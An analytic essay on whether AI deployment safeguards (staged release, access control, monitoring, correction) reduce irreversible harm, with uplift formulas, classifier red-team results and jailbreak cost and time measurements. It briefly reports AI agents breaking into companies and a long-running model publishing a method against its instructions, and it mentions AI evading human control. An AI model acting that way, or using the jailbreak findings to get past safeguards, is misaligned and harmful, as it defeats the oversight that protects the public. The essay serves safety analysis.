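# Do deployment safeguards reduce the risk of irreversible harm from AI?

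## The argument and the terms it depends on

Companies that build advanced AI models usually give some customers access to a new model before others, review how people use it, and keep its most dangerous functions away from most users. These practices, and the means of correction they make possible, are called deployment safeguards. The common defence of them is that no safeguard works perfectly, but an imperfect one is better than none. That may be close to self-evident for many everyday harms, but for irreversible harm it needs an argument, and the argument's assumptions hold for some deployments and fail for others.

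### The four practices

Staged release means giving a model to a small group first and widening access only after reviewing the results. eNCA's *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched the model this way in September 2026, starting with selected customers.

Access control limits who may use a model, which functions they may use, and whether they can obtain a copy. In May 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, to vetted people who defend critical infrastructure. They could use it to hunt for bugs and study malware, but it still blocked them from stealing credentials or writing malware, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Developers often combine access control with staged release. Days before the Astra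 launch, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that a broad release would follow but that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power.

Monitoring is automated or human review of how people use a deployed model and of what the model does. Correction is any action that stops or reduces a danger after release, from banning one account to withdrawing the model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case that involved both. OpenAI let some of its staff use a model built to work alone for long periods, monitored it, and saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. The company paused access, added a monitor that follows the model's work from start to finish and can halt it, and then restored limited access. This is OpenAI's own account. Pausing access is also much easier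 when the users are a few staff members rather than millions of customers.

All four practices act on exposure, meaning how much people use a model, who those people are, and what abilities and permissions the model has. The boundaries between the practices are a matter of convention. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, for example, treats staged release as a kind of access control. It is still useful to separate the two, because a developer restricts access to keep certain people out but stages a release to learn something before the next group gets access. If a stage ends on a fixed date regardless of the results, it is only a temporary restriction.

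### Where the practices come from

Staged release entered AI with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI at first declined to publish in full because it feared malicious use. In 2019 the company released four versions of increasing size over nine months. The intervals were meant to give time to analyse risks and benefits before the next, larger model, according to OpenAI's report on the experience, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). When OpenAI released the largest version in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. It added that it could not know of every threat, and that motivated people could build such models even if OpenAI released nothing.

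According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, several researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part in 2019, and one of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. This makes the first staged release weak evidence about whether staging works. Little misuse was seen in those months, perhaps partly because of OpenAI's caution, or perhaps only because GPT-2 was not much use to criminals. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely once such systems wrote more reliably.

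In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) observed that an AI model is both information, a file that people can copy, and a tool that they can use without holding the file. A developer can therefore let people use the model while keeping the file, an arrangement he called structured access. His early example was GPT-3, which approved users reached over the internet while the model stayed on remote servers. Structured access depends on use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and on controls on modification and reproduction, which keep users from removing the use controls.

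Shevlane also explained why withholding part of the information is a poor substitute. Researchers at Microsoft, worried about offensive output, published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either had a program that didn't work or found replacement code online and had the full chatbot. Publishing more or less of the code would not have limited them to harmless uses.

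Developers meanwhile came to value deployment as a way to learn. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, and about two years later it wrote that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* presents iterative deployment as a doctrine based on this experience. OpenAI argues that if AI progress came in one sudden jump, the only way to practice for it would be to treat today's systems with caution. Because progress has been gradual, OpenAI contends, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the present one.

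In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), who heads OpenAI, calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who took part in the GPT-2 release, disagrees that the worry was misplaced. He thinks the model warranted caution at the time, and that releasing it in stages was already iterative deployment. A precaution against a danger that did not materialise looks wasteful afterwards, even if it was sensible on the evidence available at the time.

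### What makes a harm irreversible

Irreversible harm is harm that people cannot undo, or can undo only with so much difficulty or delay that the repair no longer helps those harmed. A bank that refunds stolen savings within a week has reversed most of the damage, but a refund ten years later does little for a customer who lost a house in the meantime. In debates about AI, people use "irreversibility" to mean three different things, and safeguards affect each differently.

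One kind of irreversibility comes from an act that nobody can recall. The standard case is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that define the model. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. A model whose weights anyone can download is called open-weight, and its developer cannot withdraw it. Shevlane explains that people who share information cannot later revoke it, and that those who receive it pass it on. Such an act can also happen against the developer's plans. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, intending to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later. OpenAI's long-running model provided a smaller, harmless example. It had instructions to post its results only internally but put a training method on a public code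 site, and by the time the company closed the entry, other people had seen the method and were using it.

Publishing weights may never hurt anyone. What it removes is correction, should the model later turn out to be dangerous.

An outcome can be irreversible even when the developer has kept complete control of the model. Deaths are irreversible, and so are data leaks, because a medical record can't be made private again once strangers have copied it. Banning an attacker's account may save later victims, but it does nothing for the people the attack has already killed. A safeguard has to prevent such harm or interrupt it before it is complete.

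In its widest sense, irreversible harm means a lasting loss of society's ability to correct its course. OpenAI counts the "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible failures of AI, and its *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) calls for deliberate choices to preserve humanity's control over its future. AI systems could cause the loss by evading human control, which *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists among the capabilities that would make a model a danger to the public. It could also result from a few companies holding power that nobody else can check, a possibility Altman himself raises. Nobody has observed this kind of loss, so estimates of its likelihood rest much more on reasoning than on records. Such a loss would also damage society's means of repair, whereas after a fatal cyberattack courts, engineers and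 governments can still act to stop another.

A deployment can do well in one of these respects and poorly in another. If a model never leaves its developer's servers, the developer avoids a release that cannot be undone, but the model may still help someone cause deaths.

### The argument in premises

Set out step by step, the defence of deployment safeguards runs as follows.

1. The developer will deploy the model either way, with safeguards or without them.
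2. The safeguards stop some harms, or catch them in time.
3. The safeguards do not cause other harms of equal size.
4. Therefore the risk is lower with the safeguards than without them.

The first premise sets the baseline for judging the safeguarded deployment. It is false if the developer would otherwise have withheld the model, delayed it or restricted it to its own staff. The right comparison would then be with a world without the release. The relevant measure in that comparison is uplift, the risk that the deployment adds, which can be large even if the safeguards work fairly well.

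Such evidence exists for some models. Anthropic warned in spring 2026 that its Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release widely because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave access to a limited set of organisations instead, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported. Unrestricted release does not seem to have been a real option. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards as guiding the pace of its model development. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. None of these postponements and restrictions shows a company giving up a model for good, but they do show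 that "either way" is a claim about a particular developer's plans and can be false.

Defenders of the premise can point to competition. In its April 2026 cybersecurity plan, OpenAI expects that the strongest cyber capabilities will not stay concentrated among a few actors. If a rival is about to release an equal model, withholding this one prevents less harm. But the claim that someone will soon deploy a similar model is different from the premise, and it requires a different baseline that includes the rival's model and safeguards.

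Either of two observations would defeat the second premise. The first is that attackers get the same harmful help with trivial evasion effort, which is the time they must spend to get it despite the safeguards. The second is that response time is longer than time to harm. Time to harm runs from the first detectable sign of a danger to irreversible harm, and response time runs from the same sign to an effective correction. If response time is longer, the developer may detect every danger but correct it too late to prevent the harm. A safeguard that fails to prevent a harm in progress can still pass this test if it stops the harm from happening again.

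The word "some" makes this premise easy to satisfy. A filter that stops thousands of clumsy fraud attempts but no competent attacker satisfies it. The conclusion then holds for fraud, but the risk of irreversible harm may be unchanged. Applying the argument to irreversible harm requires showing that the safeguards stop that kind of harm, and a count of blocked requests does not show this.

The third premise fails if safeguards lead to as much harm as they prevent. The best-known way this could happen is false assurance, where people trust safeguards more than they should and act on that trust. Restricting access can also do direct damage, because a security team without a tool may fail to fix a vulnerability that an attacker finds with another tool. For that reason, TechInformed reports, OpenAI's cybersecurity plan rejects limiting the strongest cyber capabilities to a few chosen organisations,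 noting that attackers already use AI. The plan also rejects unrestricted release.

If the three premises hold, the conclusion follows even for rather bad safeguards, because preventing a single harm is enough as long as nothing is lost elsewhere.

### Lower risk and acceptable risk

That is also why people tend to infer too much from the conclusion. Safeguards can reduce a risk without making it acceptable. If they halve the chance that a model helps somebody start a pandemic, the remaining risk may well still be intolerable. In the Frontier Model Forum's description of industry practice, developers assess how effective their safeguards are and separately judge whether the residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place, is acceptable for going ahead.

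The second judgement needs a stated level of risk, so showing that safeguards are better than none is not enough. A safety case states such a level and gives a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below it in a specified setting. OpenAI concedes that some future models may carry risks that are unacceptable even relative to their benefits, and says it would then probably test them in secure settings and might limit them to trusted users.

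Sam Altman told Politico that the benefits of AI justify accepting some harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). Societies reason this way about cars and medicines. The reasoning depends on facts that the argument for safeguards leaves out, such as how large the benefits are and whether the same people receive the benefits and bear the harm. It is also easier to accept when people can revise the trade-off in light of experience, which some of those affected by an irreversible harm can never do.

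### Who disputes which step

Developers who defend gradual deployment accept the whole argument and add that use in the world reveals dangers that laboratories miss, so releasing systems now improves later safeguards. Altman repeated this claim in November 2026, after OpenAI's own agents had broken into several companies. He said that facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report. The break-ins support him in part, since the company learned something from them. They also show that the method depends on people being able to survive and repair the mistakes.

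Critics who would hold models back attack the first premise. They argue that deployment is a decision, and that a safeguard should not get credit for reducing the risk from a decision nobody had to make. The strictest critics want governments to ban autonomous, general-purpose systems smarter than humans. Anderljung and colleagues take a position between a ban and release on the developer's own terms. They would base the decision on a risk assessment, with outcomes ranging from unrestricted deployment to none at all. The camps have also moved closer together. Landymore reports that at the end of November 2026, Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on development.

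Advocates of open release doubt the second premise. They argue that restriction inconveniences honest users while capable adversaries build or steal what they want. The copies of GPT-2 that outsiders made within months are an early example. Openness also has benefits, as Shevlane grants, because researchers and product developers can modify an open model and build on it. The objection is strongest where a rival model is already available for download. Where none is, the months an outsider needs to catch up may be worth having, and a developer who publishes the weights because restriction seems futile cannot restrict access later if that assumption proves wrong.

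## Choosing the baseline and estimating the risk

The dispute over whether a rival's model makes restriction futile is about which baseline to use. Three are in common use: the same model released without safeguards, no deployment at all, and whatever rivals would supply if this developer held back. A deployment can look good against one baseline and bad against another, so anyone who claims that safeguards reduce risk has to specify the baseline.

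### One release against three baselines

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model weights in two forms. A small number of vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, and the general public got Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content. When the classifiers flag a request about hacking, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

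Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair allows an unusually direct comparison with an unsafeguarded release. In one test the AI had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. The model without safeguards succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. In a different exploit test the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. That test was a standard benchmark rather than an attack on the classifiers, so it gives the catch rate for users who don't try to evade them. The flag came after 27 turns on average, which gives the stronger model some time to work before the weaker one takes over.

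If the baseline is not deploying the model, the added risk depends on what Anthropic was already selling. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, which was already on the market. That conclusion is reasonable if the classifiers work, but it doesn't count the risk that Opus 4.8 already poses. A developer that compares each release only with its previous one can add a little risk every time without ever having to account for the total.

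For the third comparison, with what others supply, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. The scale measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that December, assuming no other tool could, would have helped attackers greatly. If the model did the same thing today, it would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

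This baseline, which counts the other models an attacker could use, reflects attackers' behavior most realistically. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that someone refused by one model will probably try several others. It is also the easiest baseline to abuse. Suppose two developers offer equally dangerous models. Each can correctly show that withdrawing its own model would change nothing because attackers would use the other, yet together they have raised the risk. Developers who claim that rivals would supply the capability anyway also need to say when. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, found in 2026 that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

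The right baseline depends on the decision. An engineer deciding whether a better classifier is worth another month of work can assume the release will happen and compare the risk with and without that classifier. A board or regulator deciding whether to allow the release needs to compare it with no deployment, and should adjust that comparison for rivals only as far as there is evidence of what they will offer and when.

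### From evasion effort to expected damage

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to quantify these comparisons as part of a larger safety case. They consider novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than 30,000 dollars who spend more than two weeks trying to cause some large-scale harm. These people will spend only a limited amount of time on the attempt. An AI assistant helps them get further in that time, and safeguards use up some of it.

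The calculation starts with the world in which nobody deploys the assistant. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year, $a$, and the expected damage from a successful one, $D$. They also estimate how long people are willing to keep trying, which gives a distribution $f_T(t)$ over the time $t$, and the chance $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ that an attempt lasting that long succeeds without the assistant. The yearly risk is then

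$$R_{\text{none}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

The integral is the average chance of success over all attempts, short and long. Multiplying it by the number of attempts in a year gives the expected number of successes that year. Multiplying that by the damage per success gives the expected damage.

Next, the experts use tests of the assistant's dangerous abilities to help estimate $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$, the chance of success with help from the assistant without safeguards. Replacing $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ with this higher curve gives the risk of releasing the assistant without safeguards.

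Safeguards then slow the attacker down. Say a novice would put $Q$ harmful requests a day to an unsafeguarded assistant, so that $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days. With safeguards the same requests take an additional $E(r)$ days, the evasion effort. The attacker reaches the same chance of success as before, only later:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

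On a graph of success against time, this moves every point of the curve to the right by the time the attacker has lost. The risk with safeguards, and the uplift $U$ from the safeguarded deployment, follow directly:

$$R_{\text{post}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt \qquad\qquad U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

The developer measures $E(r)$ by hiring a red team, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to the harm in question, and the red team tries to get the assistant to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each tester relating hours spent to requests fulfilled, and the developer combines and extrapolates the curves.

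Account bans need separate treatment because testers who keep losing their accounts stop finding anything. Clymer and colleagues would let testers continue, tell them when they would have been banned, and add a time penalty to their score. A second team would determine the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks for new accounts.

$E(r)$ is the only quantity in the formulas that comes directly from a test of the safeguards. The number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and their chance of success without AI are expert judgements. Clymer and colleagues call the result "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none.

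### A worked example

In a made-up example, novices make 10 attempts a year, each attempt lasts 100 days, and each success causes $1 billion in damage. An attempt has a 1% chance of success without the assistant and a 5% chance with the assistant but no safeguards. The safeguards take up 60 of the 100 days, and the 40 days left for useful work give a 2% chance of success. Because all attempts last equally long, the integral reduces to a single probability.

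| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected damage per year | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment | 1% | 0.1 billion dollars | 10% |
| Deployment without safeguards | 5% | 0.5 billion dollars | 40% |
| Deployment with safeguards | 2% | 0.2 billion dollars | 18% |

Release without safeguards adds $0.4 billion of expected damage a year, and release with safeguards adds $0.1 billion, so the safeguards remove three quarters of the added risk. Even with safeguards, deployment doubles the risk that existed before. Both results are correct, so a developer could quote the first and a critic the second.

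For irreversible harm, the last column may matter more than the average, although it is not part of the method. If a single success would be a catastrophe that nobody can repair, the important number is the chance of getting through the year without any successes. That chance is 90% without the deployment and 82% with the safeguarded deployment.

If a rival's assistant already gives attackers a 3% chance, expected damage is 0.3 billion dollars a year even when the developer withholds its own assistant. Releasing the developer's assistant with safeguards leaves the figure at 0.3 billion, provided that attackers use whichever assistant serves them best and don't combine the two. Releasing it without safeguards raises the figure to 0.5 billion. The safeguarded release therefore adds no expected damage, and the safeguards prevent 0.2 billion dollars of expected damage a year, down from 0.3 billion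 without the rival.

Suppose that success with the assistant rises linearly, by one percentage point for every 20 days of useful work, which fits the 2% at 40 days and the 5% at 100. The deployment then adds no risk if evading the safeguards takes at least 80 of the 100 days, because the assistant would give the attacker no more than the 1% chance of success they had without it. Beyond that point a sensible attacker would ignore the assistant, so better safeguards could not reduce the risk further. If someone finds a shortcut that cuts evasion from 60 days to 10, expected damage rises to 0.45 billion dollars and most of the protection is lost.

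Using the average length of an attempt can also mislead. Suppose the chance of success still rises in a straight line with time, both with and without the assistant, but half the attackers give up after 20 days and the other half persist for 180. The average is still 100 days, and the expected damage is still 0.1 billion dollars without deployment and 0.5 billion with deployment but no safeguards. Suppose also that evading the safeguards takes 60 days, after which the attacker can reuse the method for every request. The impatient half then get nothing from the assistant, while the patient half have 120 useful days and a 6% chance of success. Expected damage with safeguards is 0.31 billion dollars instead of 0.2 billion. The safeguards now remove a little under half of the added risk, because delay works best on attackers who would have given up early anyway.

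The example is just as sensitive to the chance of success without AI. If that chance were 2% rather than 1%, the safeguarded deployment would add no risk, and if it were 0.5%, the deployment would quadruple the risk. Serious attempts at mass harm are rare, so experts have few cases from which to estimate this chance.

### Which assumptions are fragile

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the formulas.

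1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt.
2. The number of attempts a year is constant, and they occur evenly over the year.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires.
5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unsafeguarded assistant.
6. Attackers aim for a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from more.

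They concede that some of these assumptions are false, but answer that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing inputs so that errors overstate the risk. This is simple enough for the sixth assumption, where the developer can use the largest number of requests that could be useful on any day.

It is harder to be cautious about the number of attempts, which the formulas hold constant, because a capable assistant may attract people who would never have tried without it. If the safeguarded release in the worked example raised the number of attempts from 10 to 25, expected damage would return to 0.5 billion dollars, the same as with 10 attempts and no safeguards. Entering 25 attempts from the start would understate the uplift, because the formulas would also use 25 for the world without the assistant. They would give an uplift of 0.25 billion dollars, when the true increase is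 0.4 billion. A cautious developer would need separate estimates of the number of attempts with and without the assistant.

The fifth assumption could easily fail because attackers adapt. Someone who finds that the safeguards are stricter on a few topics can get those answers from textbooks or another company's model, and use this assistant for the rest. The sixty days of evasion effort measured on the full list of requests would then overstate the protection.

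The two-week minimum excludes fast harms. It may suit a project that requires months of laboratory work, but not one where a few answers are enough to cause the harm. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is difficult to justify for such threats and leave them as an open problem. Their simulation of a sudden, complete safeguard failure also concerns attempts slow enough for the developer to react to.

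Expected damage is the same whether successes come singly or in clusters, but the last column of the table depends on whether they are independent. When one person publishes a jailbreak, everybody can use it that same week, which makes both years with no successes and years with several more likely. Several disasters at once could overwhelm the people who would have to deal with them.

The formulas assume that an assistant affects risk only through time, so they can understate or overstate the risk. An assistant might help someone plan a more destructive attack, and each success would then do more damage. But methods of evading the safeguards often make the assistant's answers worse, in which case the formulas overstate the risk.

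The calculation does not cover skilled and well-funded groups. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors with chemical and biological weapons. Such groups have more time and can hire people who know how to defeat safeguards, so a developer would have to estimate their risk separately.

### What classifiers block

The best-documented comparison of a model with and without safeguards comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to screen users' requests and another to screen the model's answers as it writes them. They report two experiments, each on a different version of the system.

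In their first experiment, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break a prototype and offered up to 15,000 dollars for a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a field. Participants spent roughly 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of them got answers to all ten at even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. At full detail, nobody got answers to more than six. One report looked like a complete success, but the researchers traced it to a mistake in how they had installed the classifiers and excluded it. That is fair in a test of the classifiers themselves, but an attacker would still have benefited from the mistake.

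The prototype also refused many harmless requests. For the second experiment, Sharma and colleagues built a version for everyday use and tested it with automated attacks, using jailbreaks they had kept out of its training. The model refused over 95% of the attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers also increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. This practical version was tested only against automated attacks, so the impressive result against human attackers applies only to the prototype, which was too strict for normal use.

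A refusal rate also doesn't measure how much effort it takes to evade a safeguard. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would need 20 attempts on average, which might take an afternoon. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who keeps making suspicious requests can lose the account. But for someone who can keep trying, an increase in the refusal rate from 14% to 95% matters much less than it seems to.

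OpenAI's figures need the same care. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes this as an improvement in the model's own refusal training, which it supplements with classifiers and later review of suspicious use. A low refusal rate in this one layer does not necessarily mean that the whole system is easy to break. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it attacked GPT-5.6 Sol with all its layers in place.

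### How much effort evasion takes

Hours of work are closer to the measure needed for the uplift calculation. A year after the first classifier tests, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*) had red teams attack the older design and several successors, again with questions about weapons of mass destruction. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

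| System | Queries by the red team | High-risk weaknesses | Reported time to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 27 hours on average, for four universal jailbreaks |
| One classifier that reads each answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 100 hours, for one universal jailbreak |
| Cheaper version, with a quick first check and a thorough second one | 569,000 | 5 | 33 hours on average, for high-risk weaknesses |

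Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the older design in the 2025 competition, but participants found four in this one. The times in the table are a poor basis for ranking the designs, because one is the time for a single discovery and the others are averages over different kinds of success. They also leave out the hours spent by people who found nothing. Discovery rates are easier to compare. Participants found about 19 high-risk weaknesses per million queries in the older design and about 9 in each of the newer ones, although the rates for the newer designs are based on only two and five discoveries.

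Over 1,700 hours of testing turned up no universal jailbreak in the final version, which Cunningham and colleagues consider ready for everyday use, and it flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The low flag rate largely answers the complaint that strong classifiers must annoy honest users. The testing result is weaker evidence that the system is unbreakable, because the competition also found no universal jailbreak in the cheaper two-stage version, meaning one that drew out all the answers in nearly full detail, but experts working outside the competition found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

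Some successful attacks also made the model's answers worse. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one method of evasion and 49% under another. Such a model would be a poor source of help for a novice who can't tell good advice from bad. Cunningham and colleagues are only partly reassured by this, because the gap between the two lower scores suggests that attackers can find methods that do less damage to the answers.

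Outside testers have been more successful. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But jailbreaking had come to take more effort. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system and more than 7 hours to jailbreak another released six months later. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. It also warns that these tests measure whether a model complies, and a compliant answer can still be wrong or of no use to a beginner.

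The improvement was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies (2025) of the AI Security Institute, gave evasion times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The institute attributes such differences mostly to how much work a company puts into its defences, and finds almost no relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. An evasion time measured for one kind of harm therefore can't be used as an estimate for another kind.

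Seven hours is a large improvement on ten minutes, but in the worked example it is less than one day out of 100. If evading the safeguards took seven hours once and no time after that, the safeguards would remove only about 1% of the added risk. A novice would lose 60 eight-hour working days only if they were nearly seventy times slower than the expert, or if bans and repairs to the safeguards caused the rest of the delay. That may happen, but no published test shows it. Clymer and colleagues recommend red teams that are better than the attackers so that developers don't have to guess how slow novices are.

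Tests of a single product can give very different results, as they did for Fable 5. A public competition to break its cyber safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. It produced no universal jailbreak and only two successes on individual tasks, both among the simpler ones. The AI Security Institute, testing the launch version, got answers to single questions about hacking within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete long attacks. The institute said these interim times do not measure relative robustness and should not be compared directly with its tests of other safeguards.

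Differences between the tests explain part of the discrepancy. Participants in the competition attacked similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5 itself, and they could not automate their attacks, while the institute's testers combined manual and automated methods. Anthropic itself expects the classifiers to hold for only several days of continuous attack by top experts.

After a model is released, anyone can try to break its safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that within days of Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have broken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Such disputes are as much about definitions as about facts. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. "Critical" is the top band of its draft severity scale, so the statement doesn't rule out less serious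 jailbreaks.

FAR.AI measured the difficulty of evading safeguards in money instead of hours, and tested four companies' models under identical conditions. It estimated what an attacker using its automated tools would spend to find a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a cost of 58 dollars for Grok 4.5 across all the fields tested, and 24 dollars for cyberattacks alone. The cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than 300 dollars. FAR.AI found no such method for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would probably cost more than 14,000 dollars.

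These prices assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models expertise increased the number of successful methods about tenfold. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks. The 14,000-dollar figure is within the budget of up to 30,000 dollars that Clymer and colleagues assume for a novice, although it is a lower bound and the true price may be far higher. A company with strong safeguards can keep its own model from adding much to the danger, but an attacker willing to settle for a weaker model pays 58 dollars.

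## What a staged release can reveal before wide use

A staged release can reveal problems that red teams did not think to test for, because it gives the model to people who use it for their own purposes. How much it reveals depends mainly on how often the harm occurs. A stage of ordinary size reveals very little about rare and severe harms.

### How a stage works

At the end of each stage the developer compares the results with its criteria for going further. It then widens access, fixes something and repeats the stage, or stops.

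OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its own staff in stages before the public launch. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and they had restricted access for a period before it became more widely available to them as a coding agent. OpenAI paused any work with the model that did not meet its new safety rules. The company says this experience shaped the safeguards for the public launch, including a monitor that checks for the model acting against its instructions or its users' intentions.

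The public stages have been short. Paying ChatGPT users were due to get Astra within days of the first customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6, began on 26 June 2026 as a preview for a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) attributes this restriction to a request from the US government. The full safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), followed 13 days later. A stage of a week or two can't reveal a harm that takes months to develop, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons, such as giving defenders a head start on fixing vulnerabilities.

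A staged release also limits the damage if something is wrong. If one use in 1,000 causes harm, a stage of 10,000 uses produces about 10 harmful cases, while a billion uses produce about a million. But the developer has to notice the 10 cases and act on them, or the stage only delays the rest.

### The rule of three

Suppose a stage ends without a single case of harm. If every use has the same probability $p$ of causing harm, and the uses are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ uses without harm is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest value of $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean stage, set this chance to 5%:

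$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if the true rate were above $3/n$, a clean stage would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call $3/n$ a 95% upper bound. This does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is lower, because that probability would also depend on what people knew about the model beforehand.

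If 10,000 uses in a staged release produce no cases of harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 cases. The true number may well be zero, but the staged release alone can't rule out 300,000.

| Chance of harm per use | Chance of at least one case in 10,000 uses | Expected cases in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% | 1,000,000 |
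| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 10 |

A stage of this size is almost certain to expose a harm that occurs once in 1,000 uses. It has more than a one-in-three chance of missing a harm that occurs once in 10,000 uses, and practically no chance of exposing one that occurs once in 100 million. The ten cases expected at full scale would be a very good safety record if they were minor frauds, but a catastrophe if each were an attack that killed thousands. The stage would have given no warning of such attacks.

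A larger stage can reveal rarer harms, but it also exposes more people to them. To have a 95% chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in 100 million uses, the developer would need 300 million uses, almost a third of the planned billion. On average, three cases would occur during that stage. If the harm is irreversible, the developer would learn of it only after people had been permanently affected.

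Looking for warning signs that are more common than the harm is much better than looking for the harm itself. If a disaster occurs once in 100 million uses, and there are 10,000 failed attempts for every disaster, then one use in 10,000 is a failed attempt, and a small stage of 10,000 uses has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The developer still has to recognise the failed attempt, and if the disaster has never happened, the ratio of attempts to disasters is a guess.

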